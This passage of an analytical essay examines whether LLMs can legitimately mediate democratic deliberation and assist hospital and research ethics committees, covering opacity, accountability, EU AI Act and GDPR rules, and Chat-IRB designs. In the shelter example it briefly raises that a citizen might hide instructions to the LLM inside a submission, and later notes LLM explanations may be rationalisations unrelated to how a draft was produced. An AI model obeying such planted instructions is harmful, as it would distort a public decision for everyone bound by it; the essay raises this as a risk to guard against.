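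| Transformation | People change their views by engaging with opponents | Someone with a proxy never meets an opponent |
| Collective intelligence | Many people together make better choices | Summaries may drop rare but brilliant ideas |

They conclude that LLMs should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. A procedure for reconciling opposed interests has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They think majority voting, with constitutional protection for minorities and basic rights, meets this standard, but that LLMs do not and perhaps never will.

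Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, the unstructured discussion in which citizens form opinions and hold leaders to account. LLMs could moderate online arguments, reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism, and translate or simplify official information for people who struggle with it. They did not think the LLMs of the time could be trusted with these jobs, but they expected developers to overcome the problems.

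They acknowledge that the distinction between formal and informal is hard to maintain. They also accept that LLMs could one day help governments learn from public submissions, which feed directly into formal decisions. An LLM that ranks the news for millions of people may influence politics more than one that drafts a statement for a citizens' assembly. The best defence of their distinction is that a news feed doesn't bind anyone, and people who dislike it can switch to another.

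### The argument from opacity

Their case against LLMs in formal decisions depends mostly on conciliation. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People bound by a decision must be able to see how their judgements produced it.
2. Nobody can inspect or reproduce the way an LLM combines people's judgements.
3. Therefore a decision that an LLM settles lacks legitimacy.

Suppose a city asks residents whether to build a homeless shelter on a car park. Opponents who lose a vote can check the count, but if an LLM reads every submission and recommends building, they cannot tell whether their objections affected the recommendation or whether the LLM was biased. Somebody might even have hidden instructions to the LLM in a submission. Lazar and Manuali point out that the incentive to try such manipulation grows with the stakes.

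*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* reaches a similar conclusion on mathematical grounds. An LLM's output depends on trillions of internal values, by the paper's estimate, so nobody can retrace the computation and justify it to a user. The paper therefore argues that a simpler algorithm is often preferable to an LLM, even if it performs worse, except for frequent decisions with low stakes.

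Legitimacy more plausibly requires that people can check how their disagreement is settled than that they can see every step from their judgements to the result. Voters normally know the options, the rule and the count, but they don't know why their neighbours voted as they did. Legislatures pass texts that a few people negotiated in private, and few laws would be legitimate if opaque drafting were enough to make a decision illegitimate. A human drafter may be unable to say why she chose one phrase over another, although people can at least question her.

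The claim about reproduction is also too strong. An organiser who keeps the model, instructions, settings and random numbers can rerun the program and will often get the same text. The organiser can also remove one neighbourhood's submissions and see whether the result changes. Such tests can reveal what influenced the result, but they don't give the losers a reason they could examine.

People can inspect part of the Habermas Machine's process. Tessler and colleagues concede that LLMs do not follow fixed rules and that their opacity can undermine the legitimacy of the output. They answer that people can check the system's voting rule, but the system applies that rule to predicted rankings. They compare predicting the rankings to voting, and applying the rule to counting the votes. By that comparison, people can check the counting of votes that a machine cast.

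Their proposal to let participants see and correct the predictions would remove much of this objection, provided that people check them. Some of it would remain, because the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language, and those people would have more to correct.

The participants also cast their own votes at the end, and this ratification is the best reply to the argument from opacity. Lazar and Manuali respond that people might have preferred some other set of statements, and that they would be choosier if more were at stake. Both points are fair, but they apply to any ballot. A referendum remains legitimate even if someone could have written a better question, but it loses some legitimacy if the government writes every option and voters cannot reject them all. For ratification to confer legitimacy, participants therefore need to be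 able to add a statement of their own and to reject everything on offer.

Another reply is that much of what LLMs produce is only advice that people are free to reject, but this helps only if they sometimes reject it. As the SCHUFA case showed, an output can decide a matter even when it is called preparatory. If a council has adopted every AI-drafted recommendation for five years without debate, its opponents have much the same complaint as if the drafts were binding.

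The argument from opacity is therefore strong against an LLM that reads submissions and announces a result, but weak against one whose drafts people can amend and reject. It also has some force against summaries, because people who submit comments do not usually vote on the summary. Lazar and Manuali are less concerned about summaries than about generated group statements, but a group statement at least goes back to the people it describes.

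Because the original comments still exist, somebody can check a summary against them. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes letting participants check how the system categorised their contributions, which would catch only some errors. In one of Weinberg's invented examples, participants are split between rural clinics and urban hospitals, but the summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Each participant might accept that label for their own comment, so only someone who read comments from both sides would notice that the summary had left out the disagreement.

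### The cost of leaving people out

Keeping AI out also leaves a problem of legitimacy. Landemore puts the limit for real deliberation between a few dozen and a few hundred people. She thinks excluding everyone else creates a deficit of legitimacy that the consent of the governed cannot fully make up.

AI-mediated deliberation should therefore be compared with existing processes, including their gaps. The kidney consultation was open to inspection, but most people on the waiting list never took part. Tessler and colleagues argue that anyone who praises face-to-face discussion should also consider the disadvantage to people who are left out, since a public decision usually affects far more people than took part. Weinberg gives the example of Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a bitterly disputed piece of land. According to Weinberg, a city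 government could not previously have handled so much detailed comment.

Landemore, however, distinguishes strictly between being heard and deliberating. She discusses Martin Hilbert's proposal that citizens write down their political views and an AI system combine them into a policy programme. She thinks this could give a far more detailed picture of opinion than a poll and might be a good starting point, but that it would not confer legitimacy because citizens would not have exchanged reasons with one another. Her draft, from about 2022, mentions that DeepMind researchers were exploring a similar model. The Habermas Machine has since added critiques and votes, but its participants still never address one another, so part of her objection remains.

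She prefers two other ways of using AI. In one, large numbers of people work on different parts of a shared question while algorithms manage the complexity. In the other, many assemblies chosen by lot deliberate in rotation, and their members hear the full range of views over time. The abstract of her published chapter, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, answers its title question with "a qualified yes".

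Landemore also gives a reason to doubt that AI should be confined to informal discussion. Habermas described politics as having two tracks. Informal discussion throughout society sets the agenda, and parliaments, courts and agencies then make the decisions. Landemore objects that unorganised discussion silences some people altogether and tends to reproduce existing inequalities of power. If she is right, AI that only improves informal discussion could leave the worst exclusion in place.

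Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI would bring many more people into formal deliberation, because they think the main shortage is of citizens willing to give up their time, not of moderators. If they are right, cheaper moderation will still leave many places unfilled, and more could go unfilled if people dislike the idea of an AI moderator.

### Who stays away

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, compared how people view online deliberation when its tasks are done by AI or by human moderators. Their sample was 1,850 adults chosen to resemble the German population, and they registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data in February 2025. Each person read short descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from twelve that included choosing participants, summarising contributions and checking facts. The descriptions attributed three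 tasks to human moderators and three to AI tools. After each one, people rated their interest in taking part and the quality they expected.

| Share of ratings above the middle of the scale | Human moderators | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected quality of the deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference the AI penalty. People were especially wary of AI summarising content, organising arguments and combining opinions, the tasks experts consider most promising for it. They rated AI and humans about the same for fact-checking, even though the researchers thought AI less suited to that.

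The size of the penalty depended on people's views of AI, but not on their attitude to technology in general. The penalty averaged 0.30 points on the seven-point willingness scale, and grew by about 0.13 for each extra point on the scale of perceived AI risks. It was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, used it more often, or thought it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. Of the 761 people who explained why they had shown no interest in at least one AI-assisted session, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred human contact.

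Suppose a city invites 1,000 residents to an assembly. If these answers predicted behaviour exactly, announcing that AI would help run it would reduce the number of residents willing to take part from 474 to 400. The city could replace the missing 74 with others of the same age and education, but the replacements would tend to worry less about AI. That might not matter for an assembly on bus routes, but it would bias the result of one on whether schools should use AI. Organisers could reduce the bias by asking about attitudes to AI when they select participants, as some already ask about opinions on the assembly's topic.

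Nobody in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment used an AI tool, and stated interest is a weak guide to how people respond to a real invitation. The participants who preferred the Habermas Machine's statements had used one, but they had already agreed to take part in a paid study. The two findings are compatible, because people can dislike the prospect of an AI mediator and still like what it writes. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's finding matters more for recruitment, since most people invited will have no experience of AI in deliberation.

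The experiment also provides little evidence about legitimacy itself. The quality ratings covered fairness, trust and whether people similar to the respondent would be heard, so they come close to measuring *perceived* legitimacy. But people can distrust a fair process, as when the losers of a properly counted election call it stolen, or trust an unfair one, perhaps because they believe that a machine must be neutral. An organiser could raise perceived legitimacy by hiding the AI, which would make the process less legitimate.

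Perceptions still matter, because if sceptics avoid an assembly, it no longer represents them, even if their fears are unjustified. To measure acceptance more directly, researchers could hold deliberations with either a human or an AI mediator, then ask participants whose preferred option lost whether they accept the result.

### Human partners and private owners

People who do take part may end up arguing with a machine. In the draft paper *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, the political theorist Lowry Pressly (2026) imagines Citibot, a free, publicly owned chatbot that discusses politics at least as well as people do. Pressly argues that even Citibot could not be a full partner in democratic deliberation.

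Partners in deliberation are equals who must live under the laws they make, and each can hold the other to account. Citibot does not have to obey those laws, and no court can punish it. Only its users can end the exchange, by closing the app. Citizens can demand reasons from one another because the state will force them all to comply with the outcome. In Pressly's view, a machine lacks the standing to take part in that exchange of reasons on the same terms.

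If this is right, citizens owe one another a hearing that a machine cannot give on their behalf. An LLM might present every argument a citizen's opponents would have made, and answer hers patiently, but her opponents would still not have heard her. This is a good objection to replacing opponents with chatbots or proxies, but a much weaker one to using an LLM to translate between two people who are talking to each other.

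Pressly is wary even of such help, because people who get used to a patient, well-informed machine may lose their tolerance for fellow citizens who are slow, rude or confused. Some studies have found that AI mediation makes people more tolerant of opposing views. Pressly replies that people may tolerate a view reworded by a machine but not the person who holds it. Both effects are possible, and researchers could test for them by having people meet face to face after using an AI mediator.

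The argument shows that something valuable is missing when people deliberate only with machines, but not that the resulting decision is illegitimate. A postal referendum can be legitimate even if many voters never discuss the question with someone who disagrees.

Citibot is publicly owned, but most real tools are not. Weinberg warns that a few AI laboratories and civic technology firms control the systems that AI-mediated deliberation depends on. A firm can withdraw its product, change the terms or alter how the software behaves. It also decides, without a democratic mandate, which voices to bring forward and what counts as relevant. Weinberg compares this to privatising the machinery of elections, with far less regulatory scrutiny. Public bodies often lack staff who can assess the software, and they routinely waive their audit rights or use them badly.

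Private ownership makes opacity worse. If a firm retires the model that a city used, nobody can rerun the consultation to investigate a complaint. Private ownership can also create a conflict of interest, most obviously if an AI company's model mediates an assembly on how to regulate AI companies. The designers of the Habermas Machine, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list who should train and run such systems among the open questions.

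Weinberg recommends open-source public platforms, certification and regular audits. Publicly owned platforms would still need the audits, because a governing party could also adjust a state-run mediator in its own favour. An independent body would need the access and expertise to test the system, whoever owned it.

### Committees that nobody elects

A hospital's ethics committee gets its standing from the hospital that appoints it, from its members' professional training and, for a research ethics committee, from the law. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI mediation could help "quasi-democratic" organisations such as school boards and neighbourhood associations. Those bodies represent residents or members, whereas an ethics committee has no electorate. Patients never expected its opinion to come from their own judgements, so the first premise of the argument from opacity does not apply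 to them in its original form.

American rules give institutional review boards the power to approve studies. If a board lets an AI recommendation settle the question, it passes that power to a system the law never authorised to use it, even if everyone can inspect how the system works. But an opaque system that drew attention to a neglected risk would leave the board's legitimacy intact, provided that the members then judged the risk for themselves.

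Epistemic views of legitimacy have more influence in hospitals than in politics, because people trust ethics committees partly for their expertise. If researchers could show that a tool helped committees protect participants better, that would be a strong reason to use it. But expertise cannot be the whole basis of a committee's legitimacy, because there would then be little reason for the rules to require a non-scientist member.

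A clinical ethics committee usually only advises, and a competent patient's own consent is what makes treatment legitimate. An AI-assisted opinion does little harm to that legitimacy if the patient knows where the opinion came from and feels free to reject it. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so legitimacy depends more on the relatives and doctors who decide. A family that speaks little of the hospital's language may also be effectively excluded from a meeting they attend, and a good translation tool could help them take part.

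Some hospital decisions are closer to legislation. A rule about who gets the last intensive care bed in an epidemic binds thousands of people who never consented to it. Medical knowledge alone cannot justify such a rule, just as it could not settle the choice between the kidney designs. Nor is a professional mandate enough for the committee that writes the rule. The people who may be refused a bed have a claim to be heard before the committee decides, and to see how it chose between them.

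## Accountability

Even people who accept a committee's right to decide may want someone to explain its decision. Suppose a man has been on a ventilator for five weeks after a severe stroke, and his doctor asks the hospital's clinical ethics committee whether to continue treatment. An AI system drafts a recommendation to stop, with a page of reasons. The committee adopts the draft after a short discussion, and the doctor accepts the advice. The man's wife objects. He once told her he would want every chance, and she asks why people who never met him have concluded otherwise.

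Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, be questioned on it and bear the consequences. In this case it has three parts:

- **Giving reasons** means telling the wife why treatment should stop.
- **Being open to challenge** means hearing her objection and being able to change the decision because of it.
- **Bearing consequences** means having to put a mistake right, which could involve anything from an apology to losing a seat on the committee.

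An institution can provide one of these without the others. A receptionist may explain a decision she cannot change, and a hospital may pay a family compensation without explaining anything. Judges give reasons, and a higher court can overturn their rulings, but they are rarely punished for an honest mistake.

Accountability is also different from causing an outcome. A storm can cut the power to a ventilator, but nobody can demand reasons from it. A hospital director may have to answer for someone else's mistake. Legal liability is narrower than accountability because it concerns whether a court can punish someone or order them to pay. The wife might lose a negligence claim because the doctors had acted competently, but the hospital would still owe her an explanation.

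### Who could explain the decision

Four parties had a hand in the recommendation, and each can explain a different part of it.

| Who | What they can explain | What they may be unable to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | Why they found the draft convincing, if they did | Why the system favoured stopping |
| The doctor | The patient's condition and chances of recovery | The moral reasoning, if the committee passed on only a conclusion |
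| The hospital | Why it bought the system and what rules it set for using it | Why treatment should stop for this patient |
| The supplier | How it built and tested the system | Anything about this patient |

The wife could speak to all four and still not get an answer. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands.

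The members matter most because, as the table also shows, only they had the job of weighing the moral reasons in this case. If they cannot explain the recommendation, nobody else is likely to be able to.

*Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) describes a real case that shows the value of a good explanation. A 17-year-old, HIV-positive since birth, began refusing his medication in hospital. The nurses were distressed by the risk to his health and by the thought of forcing the drugs on him. A clinical ethicist agreed with them that forcing a patient to take a single life-saving dose can sometimes be right. But this patient would need two doses a day indefinitely, and the treatment could only work in the long run if he cooperated. The staff could then explain to his family and their colleagues why his case was different.

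If a program had recommended respecting the patient's refusal without giving reasons, the staff could have inferred only that his autonomy outweighed the benefit to his health. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football result by saying that the winners scored more points. METHAD's weights would not explain why one principle mattered more than another.

An LLM can write the kind of explanation the ethicist gave. Byrnes and Robinson consider using one to explain another program's recommendation, but object that the explanation would only be an after-the-fact rationalisation. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to finish in time for golf. When the patient asks why, he looks up common medical reasons for a caesarean and gives her one. The reason may be a good one, but it isn't why he recommended the caesarean.

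The example is a better warning about committees than about LLMs. Members who read an LLM's argument, check it against the patient's file and find it convincing can honestly give it to the wife as their own reason. But if the members adopted the draft because it looked competent and the meeting was running late, and then read its reasons to the wife, they would be doing what the obstetrician did.

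### Why approval may not be enough

The committee's vote identifies who approved the recommendation. The argument that this falls short of accountability has four steps:

1. To answer for a decision, a person must have reasons for it.
2. People who adopt an AI system's draft may have no reasons of their own.
3. The AI system cannot answer for the decision in their place.
4. Therefore a committee can approve a decision that nobody can answer for.

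People in authority often adopt drafts written by others, and we still hold them accountable. Law clerks draft judgments for judges, and company directors approve papers that they could not have written.

A person can be accountable for a decision without having written it. A judge who studies a clerk's draft and agrees with it has reasons for the ruling and can answer for it, but a judge who signs a ruling without reading it cannot, whoever wrote it.

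A judge can ask her clerk about things his draft does not cover, such as why he relied on one precedent and ignored another. He may remember an argument that he considered and dropped, or admit that he missed something. An LLM would also answer such questions, but its answers might have little to do with how it produced the draft.

A clerk can be wrong about his own reasons, but he has a duty to be honest, can testify at an inquiry and can lose his job. An LLM cannot be penalised, so questioning it cannot hold anyone to account.

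A human adviser can also question the people who asked for advice. Byrnes and Robinson describe an ethics consultation as two-way education, in which the staff explain the patient's situation and the ethicist explains what matters morally about it. A program depends on what someone types in, and even LLMs that can ask follow-up questions depend on whoever answers them. In the ventilator case, an ethicist would probably have talked to the wife and heard what her husband had told her.

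The argument is therefore a valid objection to committees that substitute the draft for their own thinking, but it does not rule out AI drafting. Staff drafts carry less risk because the person who wrote them can usually be found and questioned. Members who use an AI draft have to be able to answer questions about it themselves.

### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

Suppose the draft said that patients like this man almost never recover, when about one in eight do. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally blame the maker or the user of a machine because one of them could predict or control what it did. When a machine learns its behaviour from data, its maker may be unable to predict a particular output and its user unable to control it, so it seems unfair to blame either.

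The accountability gap is real, but it is smaller when a system gives advice than when it acts alone. The draft could not turn off a ventilator. The hospital chose to use the system, the committee chose to adopt the draft, and the doctor chose to follow the advice. Perhaps nobody foresaw this particular mistake, but all of them could have foreseen that the system would sometimes make mistakes, and someone could have checked the recovery rate.

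Separating the parts of accountability also helps. It may be hard to decide who deserves to suffer for an unforeseeable error, but a hospital can decide in advance who will explain a recommendation and who will hear objections to it. The wife needs an explanation and someone to hear her objections, whether or not anyone is to blame.

The opposite danger is that everyone blames the nearest human. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a junior doctor typed in the case and passed the draft to the committee. She had ten minutes, could not see where the recovery rate came from, and was following a hospital policy to trust the system. If the hospital disciplines her and changes nothing else, the next patient will be no safer.

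Byrnes and Robinson argue that responsibility depends partly on authority. The more authority a hospital gives to a program's recommendations, the less power staff have to reject them, and the less the hospital can fairly blame staff for the results. Byrnes and Robinson describe a dilemma in which staff who may ignore the program will follow it only when they already agree, so it adds nothing, but if staff must follow it, nobody can stop its mistakes.

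The second half of the dilemma is convincing, but the first is overstated. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion does not have to follow it, and may still learn something that changes her mind. Advice without reasons is much less likely to teach her anything, so the objection is stronger against a bare number than against a written argument.

When a clinical decision informed by AI-mediated deliberation is questioned, the supplier can point to a contract under which its product only offers suggestions. The hospital can point to the committee, the committee to the doctor who makes the final decision, and the doctor to the committee's advice. The blame may then fall on whoever signed the last form. Public bodies have a similar problem with the companies that supply consultation software. According to Weinberg, their contracts often contain accountability clauses that are unenforceable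 in practice.

### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, which apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

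*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias, and that the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how much time a committee has for each case.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects people's power to reject an AI system's output, but it does not require them to have reasons for accepting it. Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons, because it gives people affected by decisions made using certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

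The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that uses an AI system for ethics advice today must still take steps to help its staff understand AI, though it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

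The Act's list of sensitive uses does not mention clinical ethics advice or public deliberation, so it is unclear whether the Act will treat such a system as high-risk. The best guide is the examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which also appear on the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Essential Services* pages. The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The last three rows of the table are inferences from the list and the examples.

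| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judge's reasoning | Yes | It helps a court apply the law to the facts |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim to care | Yes | It materially influences the decision, even though the official remains responsible |
| Ranks patients in an emergency department | Yes | The list includes emergency triage |
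| Drafts a clinical ethics committee's advice | Unclear | The advice is usually not binding, but it may affect access to healthcare |
| Helps a research ethics committee review a study | Probably not | The list does not mention it |
| Summarises views for a citizens' assembly | Probably not | The rules on democratic processes cover only elections and referendums |

The fourth row is the ventilator case. The European Commission counts AI tools used by out-of-court dispute resolution bodies as high-risk only if the outcome has legal effects, which excludes non-binding recommendations. By analogy, a tool that drafts an ethics committee's advice would not count as high-risk either, even in a hospital where doctors always follow that advice.

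But the list also covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential services, including healthcare. If a public hospital used AI drafts to help decide who keeps an intensive care bed, a regulator might well apply this rule. The rule might not cover a private hospital unless it was acting for a public authority. A tool sold to guide treatment could also count as a medical device, which can be classed as high-risk under a separate rule.

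Most tools for public deliberation seem to fall outside the list. The rule on elections and referendums applies only if the supplier intends the system to influence the result or how people vote. It covers an app that recommends a party to a voter, but not neutral analysis of public opinion. Even an assembly held before a referendum, like Ireland's on abortion, could probably use AI summaries without falling under the rule.

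The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies, and the AI Act leaves it intact. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented, and stricter conditions apply to health data. A hospital that relies on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

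Stopping a ventilator has a significant effect, so the dispute would be about the word "solely". The hospital would say that a committee and a doctor both approved the recommendation. But in the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The wife's lawyer could argue that the same applies to a draft that the committee nearly always adopts. No ruling described here settles whether that reasoning extends from a score to a written ethical argument. The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, so she would do best to raise the point while her husband is alive.

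Article 22 would rarely help someone who objects to an AI-assisted public consultation, because it concerns decisions about individuals. A resident who thinks an AI summary ignored her comment on a new transport plan would have to rely on other law, such as a duty to consult fairly.

### What a record would have to contain

These rights are of little use if nobody can find out what happened. The committee's minutes might record only that it "considered the case and recommended withdrawal of treatment". An independent person would need much more information to review the decision.

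| What a reviewer needs to know | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| What information the system received | The full case description, the instructions and the name of whoever wrote them |
| Which system produced the draft | The model, version, settings and date |
| What the committee saw | Every draft, including those it rejected |
| What people changed | The draft and the adopted text side by side |
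| Which facts they checked | The source for the chances of recovery and the patient's wishes, and who checked them |
| Why they agreed | The members' reasons in their own words, the alternatives they discussed and any dissent |
| Who can reconsider the decision | The doctor responsible and the person who hears objections |

Suppose the case description states that the patient "has expressed no wishes about treatment". A nurse had written down what he told his wife, but the person who typed in the case missed the note. With the full record, a reviewer could find the error quickly and rerun the system with the missing sentence added to see whether the recommendation changed. Even if it did not, the committee would have to consider whether the patient's words should have changed its conclusion.

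Automatic logs would not be enough for this. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but a grieving family may take longer than that to complain. Logs may also show when someone used a system but not why the committee agreed with it. The hospital's contract should also require the supplier to keep the same version of the model available for reruns.

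Even a full record may not show members' own reasoning, because they can ask an LLM to write their reasons for them, so a reviewer should also question them in person. A detailed record also takes time, contains sensitive health data and may make members less willing to voice doubts. A hospital could let only reviewers see the record and give the family a plain summary. It need not keep such a record when someone uses AI only to correct spelling.

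Public consultations need a different record because thousands of people contribute. Weinberg suggests that organisers work with independent auditors to record how they weighed or discarded citizens' input, and trace what they kept into the resulting laws or policies. Citizens often complain that their recommendations disappear without a response, and this record could show where that happened.

In the hospital consultation with 1,000 replies, this would mean being able to trace the 12 reports of serious illness from the original comments through the themes and the summary to the final decision. If the reports disappeared when the software sorted the comments, the organisers would have to explain why nobody noticed. If the officials received the reports and went ahead anyway, they would have to give their reasons.

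## What human ethics committees are for, and what AI can do in them

A clinical trial in Britain, Germany or the United States needs an ethics committee's approval before it can start, and the rules specify in some detail who must sit on the committee. They require a committee even though one trained ethicist would be quicker and easier to question afterwards.

Suppose a professor wants to interview women about violence by their partners. Each woman will take home a leaflet with the name of the study and a phone number. The university's ethicist reads the application, finds the consent form clear and the data secure, and sees no reason to object.

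### Why one expert is not enough

An ethicist who reviews a professor's study may work for the same university, which wants the professor's grant. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, requires a committee that can resist undue influence from researchers, sponsors and anyone else. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), a joint policy of the Health Research Authority and the devolved governments, lists employers, lobby groups, money and market forces among the sources of pressure. UK members are unpaid, committees may not charge for a review, and a member with a conflict of interest must declare it and, if necessary, stay out of the review. In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, lets such a member answer the board's questions but not take part in the review.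 Members still have interests under these rules, but a whole committee is harder to pressure than one colleague.

An AI tool has no career to protect, so it could raise an awkward point about a senior professor's study that a junior committee member would keep quiet about. But people choose the tool and tell it what to look for. According to Appalachian State University's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool*, administrators and non-technical staff can change the tool's instructions. This is convenient, but it also means that a university could make every review more lenient by editing a paragraph, which would be harder to notice than a phone call asking the committee's chair for leniency.

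A different problem arises if the researcher and the board use the same model. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives researchers a prompt that asks Claude to check all their documents against the board's own policies before they submit. That should catch plenty of mistakes, but if the board then runs Claude over the same files, a clean result mostly repeats the first check. AI could also make worse a habit that Thomas Harter, who chairs an American hospital board, describes in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025): researchers assume that the board will catch their errors, while the board assumes that the researchers have got the science right.

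Committees also deliberately include people with different backgrounds. The Declaration of Helsinki calls for at least one member of the general public. In the UK, a committee meeting needs five members, including the chair and at least one lay member (someone not professionally involved in research). American boards that regularly review studies of vulnerable groups must consider including someone who has worked with those groups. In the interview study, a member who had worked in a women's refuge might see at once that a violent partner could find the leaflet, a risk the ethicist missed.

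Even two people with similar training notice different things. In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025) gave two ethicists a real proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products. One ethicist raised five issues and the other ten, and only three were the same. A university relying on just one of them would have missed either two or seven of the twelve issues they raised between them.

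The researchers also ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times each on the proposal. All ten reports included the three issues that the ethicists shared, and seven included data security, which neither ethicist had mentioned. One ethicist asked whether a study of public videos counts as research on human subjects, but none of the reports covered this question. All five GPT-4o reports discussed bias in the choice of whom to study, and no Claude report did, so running one model again is a poor substitute for finding another reader. The test used a single proposal, from a group led by one of the three researchers, but it suggests that an LLM can be a useful extra reader.

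An LLM might well have noticed the problem with the leaflet too. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Chat-IRB?* that an LLM could advise researchers to give contact details in a form that family members won't recognise as related to research. It could also explain technical terms to lay members so they could say more. But if all the members read the AI report before the application, they start from the same list of issues, and the committee loses some of the variety it was set up to provide.

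Research ethics committees are rather bad at hearing from the people affected. The researcher may attend the meeting, but the future participants usually do not. UK committees do not investigate whether what applicants tell them is true, although they do consider whether the researchers involved patients or the public in designing the study. Clinical ethics committees can do better, because the patient's family is often in the hospital.

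AI could help a little here, for instance by translating for a family or sorting comments from fifty women who have used a refuge. But it cannot replace site visits, as Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) note in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*. A committee could also be tempted to ask an LLM how abused women would feel about the study and count the answer as consultation. The LLM would then be standing in for people whom someone could have asked.

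The last reason for having a committee is that it can refuse approval. In the UK, a study that needs review cannot start without a favourable opinion. American law allows an experienced reviewer to approve some low-risk studies alone, but only the full board can reject one. The board's refusal is binding, whereas an ethicist who says no is just one employee obstructing another. Most clinical ethics committees only advise, so they have no power of refusal that AI could weaken.

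An AI tool need not affect this authority, because a committee could treat it like a specialist referee. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document*, a referee is not a member of the committee, answers only the questions it asks, does not count towards the five and takes no part in the decision. The minutes record the referee's advice. Members would still face informal pressure if the tool found no problems and they wanted to refuse an application, because they would have to justify the refusal to a senior researcher who had the tool's favourable report.

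### How Chat-IRB would work

A general chatbot has learned a lot about research ethics, but it has no access to a particular board's past decisions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a model adapted to each board, or to a central board that serves many institutions.

Developers would first collect the board's past applications, decision letters, minutes and policies, along with the relevant laws and literature. They would then choose an existing LLM. A smaller one with downloadable weights could run on the institution's own servers, which would help keep applications confidential. Next, they would fine-tune the LLM (train it further on specialised text), once with material about ethics review in general and once with the board's own records, so that its answers resemble the board's.

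The LLM could also draw on relevant documents. Software turns each passage in them into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. When the interview study arrives, the software finds the closest passages, perhaps from a 2019 decision about research in a refuge, and gives them to the LLM with the application. Members can open that decision and check that it supports what the LLM wrote, but they would find it much harder to notice a relevant decision that the search had missed.

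Before a board used the system, board staff, members, lawyers and others would test it, partly by comparing its recommendations with past decisions on similar cases. Once the system was in use, regular audits would compare its recommendations with the board's final decisions, and developers would use the differences to train it further.

This last step has a flaw. Board members may have read the recommendation before they decide. If they have started to defer to it, the differences will shrink and the audit will show an improvement. To tell whether the model is getting better or members are deferring more, an auditor would need some decisions that members reached without seeing the recommendation.

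### From clerical to moral

Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe four uses of AI in ethics review boards. In screening, the system checks a new application for gaps and obvious concerns and recommends what kind of review it needs. In preliminary review, it writes a report with a summary, relevant precedents and a tentative assessment of risks and benefits. In consistency checking, it compares the board's proposed decision with past decisions and current guidelines. In decision support, members ask it questions during their discussion.

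In SPIRIT's interview *Chat-IRB?*, Joel Seah, one of the paper's authors, calls screening and summaries "mundane" uses and the others more substantive. Each of the four uses includes very different kinds of tasks, so they are too broad to divide this way. The table orders some of these tasks from the most clerical to the most moral.

| Task | Use | What members can check it against |
|---|---|---|
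| Notice a missing form, or two documents that disagree | Screening | The documents |
| Mark jargon in a leaflet for participants | Screening | The leaflet |
| Find past decisions and guidelines | Decision support | The texts it found, but not the ones it missed |
| Summarise the study | Preliminary review | The application, if they still read it |
| Recommend a category of review | Screening | Often nothing, because the full board may never see the study |
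| Object that a decision departs from earlier ones | Consistency checking | The earlier decisions, which may have been wrong |
| Weigh the risks against the benefits | Preliminary review | Their own judgement |

The category of review belongs low in the table. American boards sort studies into those exempt from review, those that one or a few members can review quickly, and those that need the full board. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, a director of regulatory affairs whom Kusterbeck interviewed, includes this sorting among the administrative jobs that AI could do at low risk.

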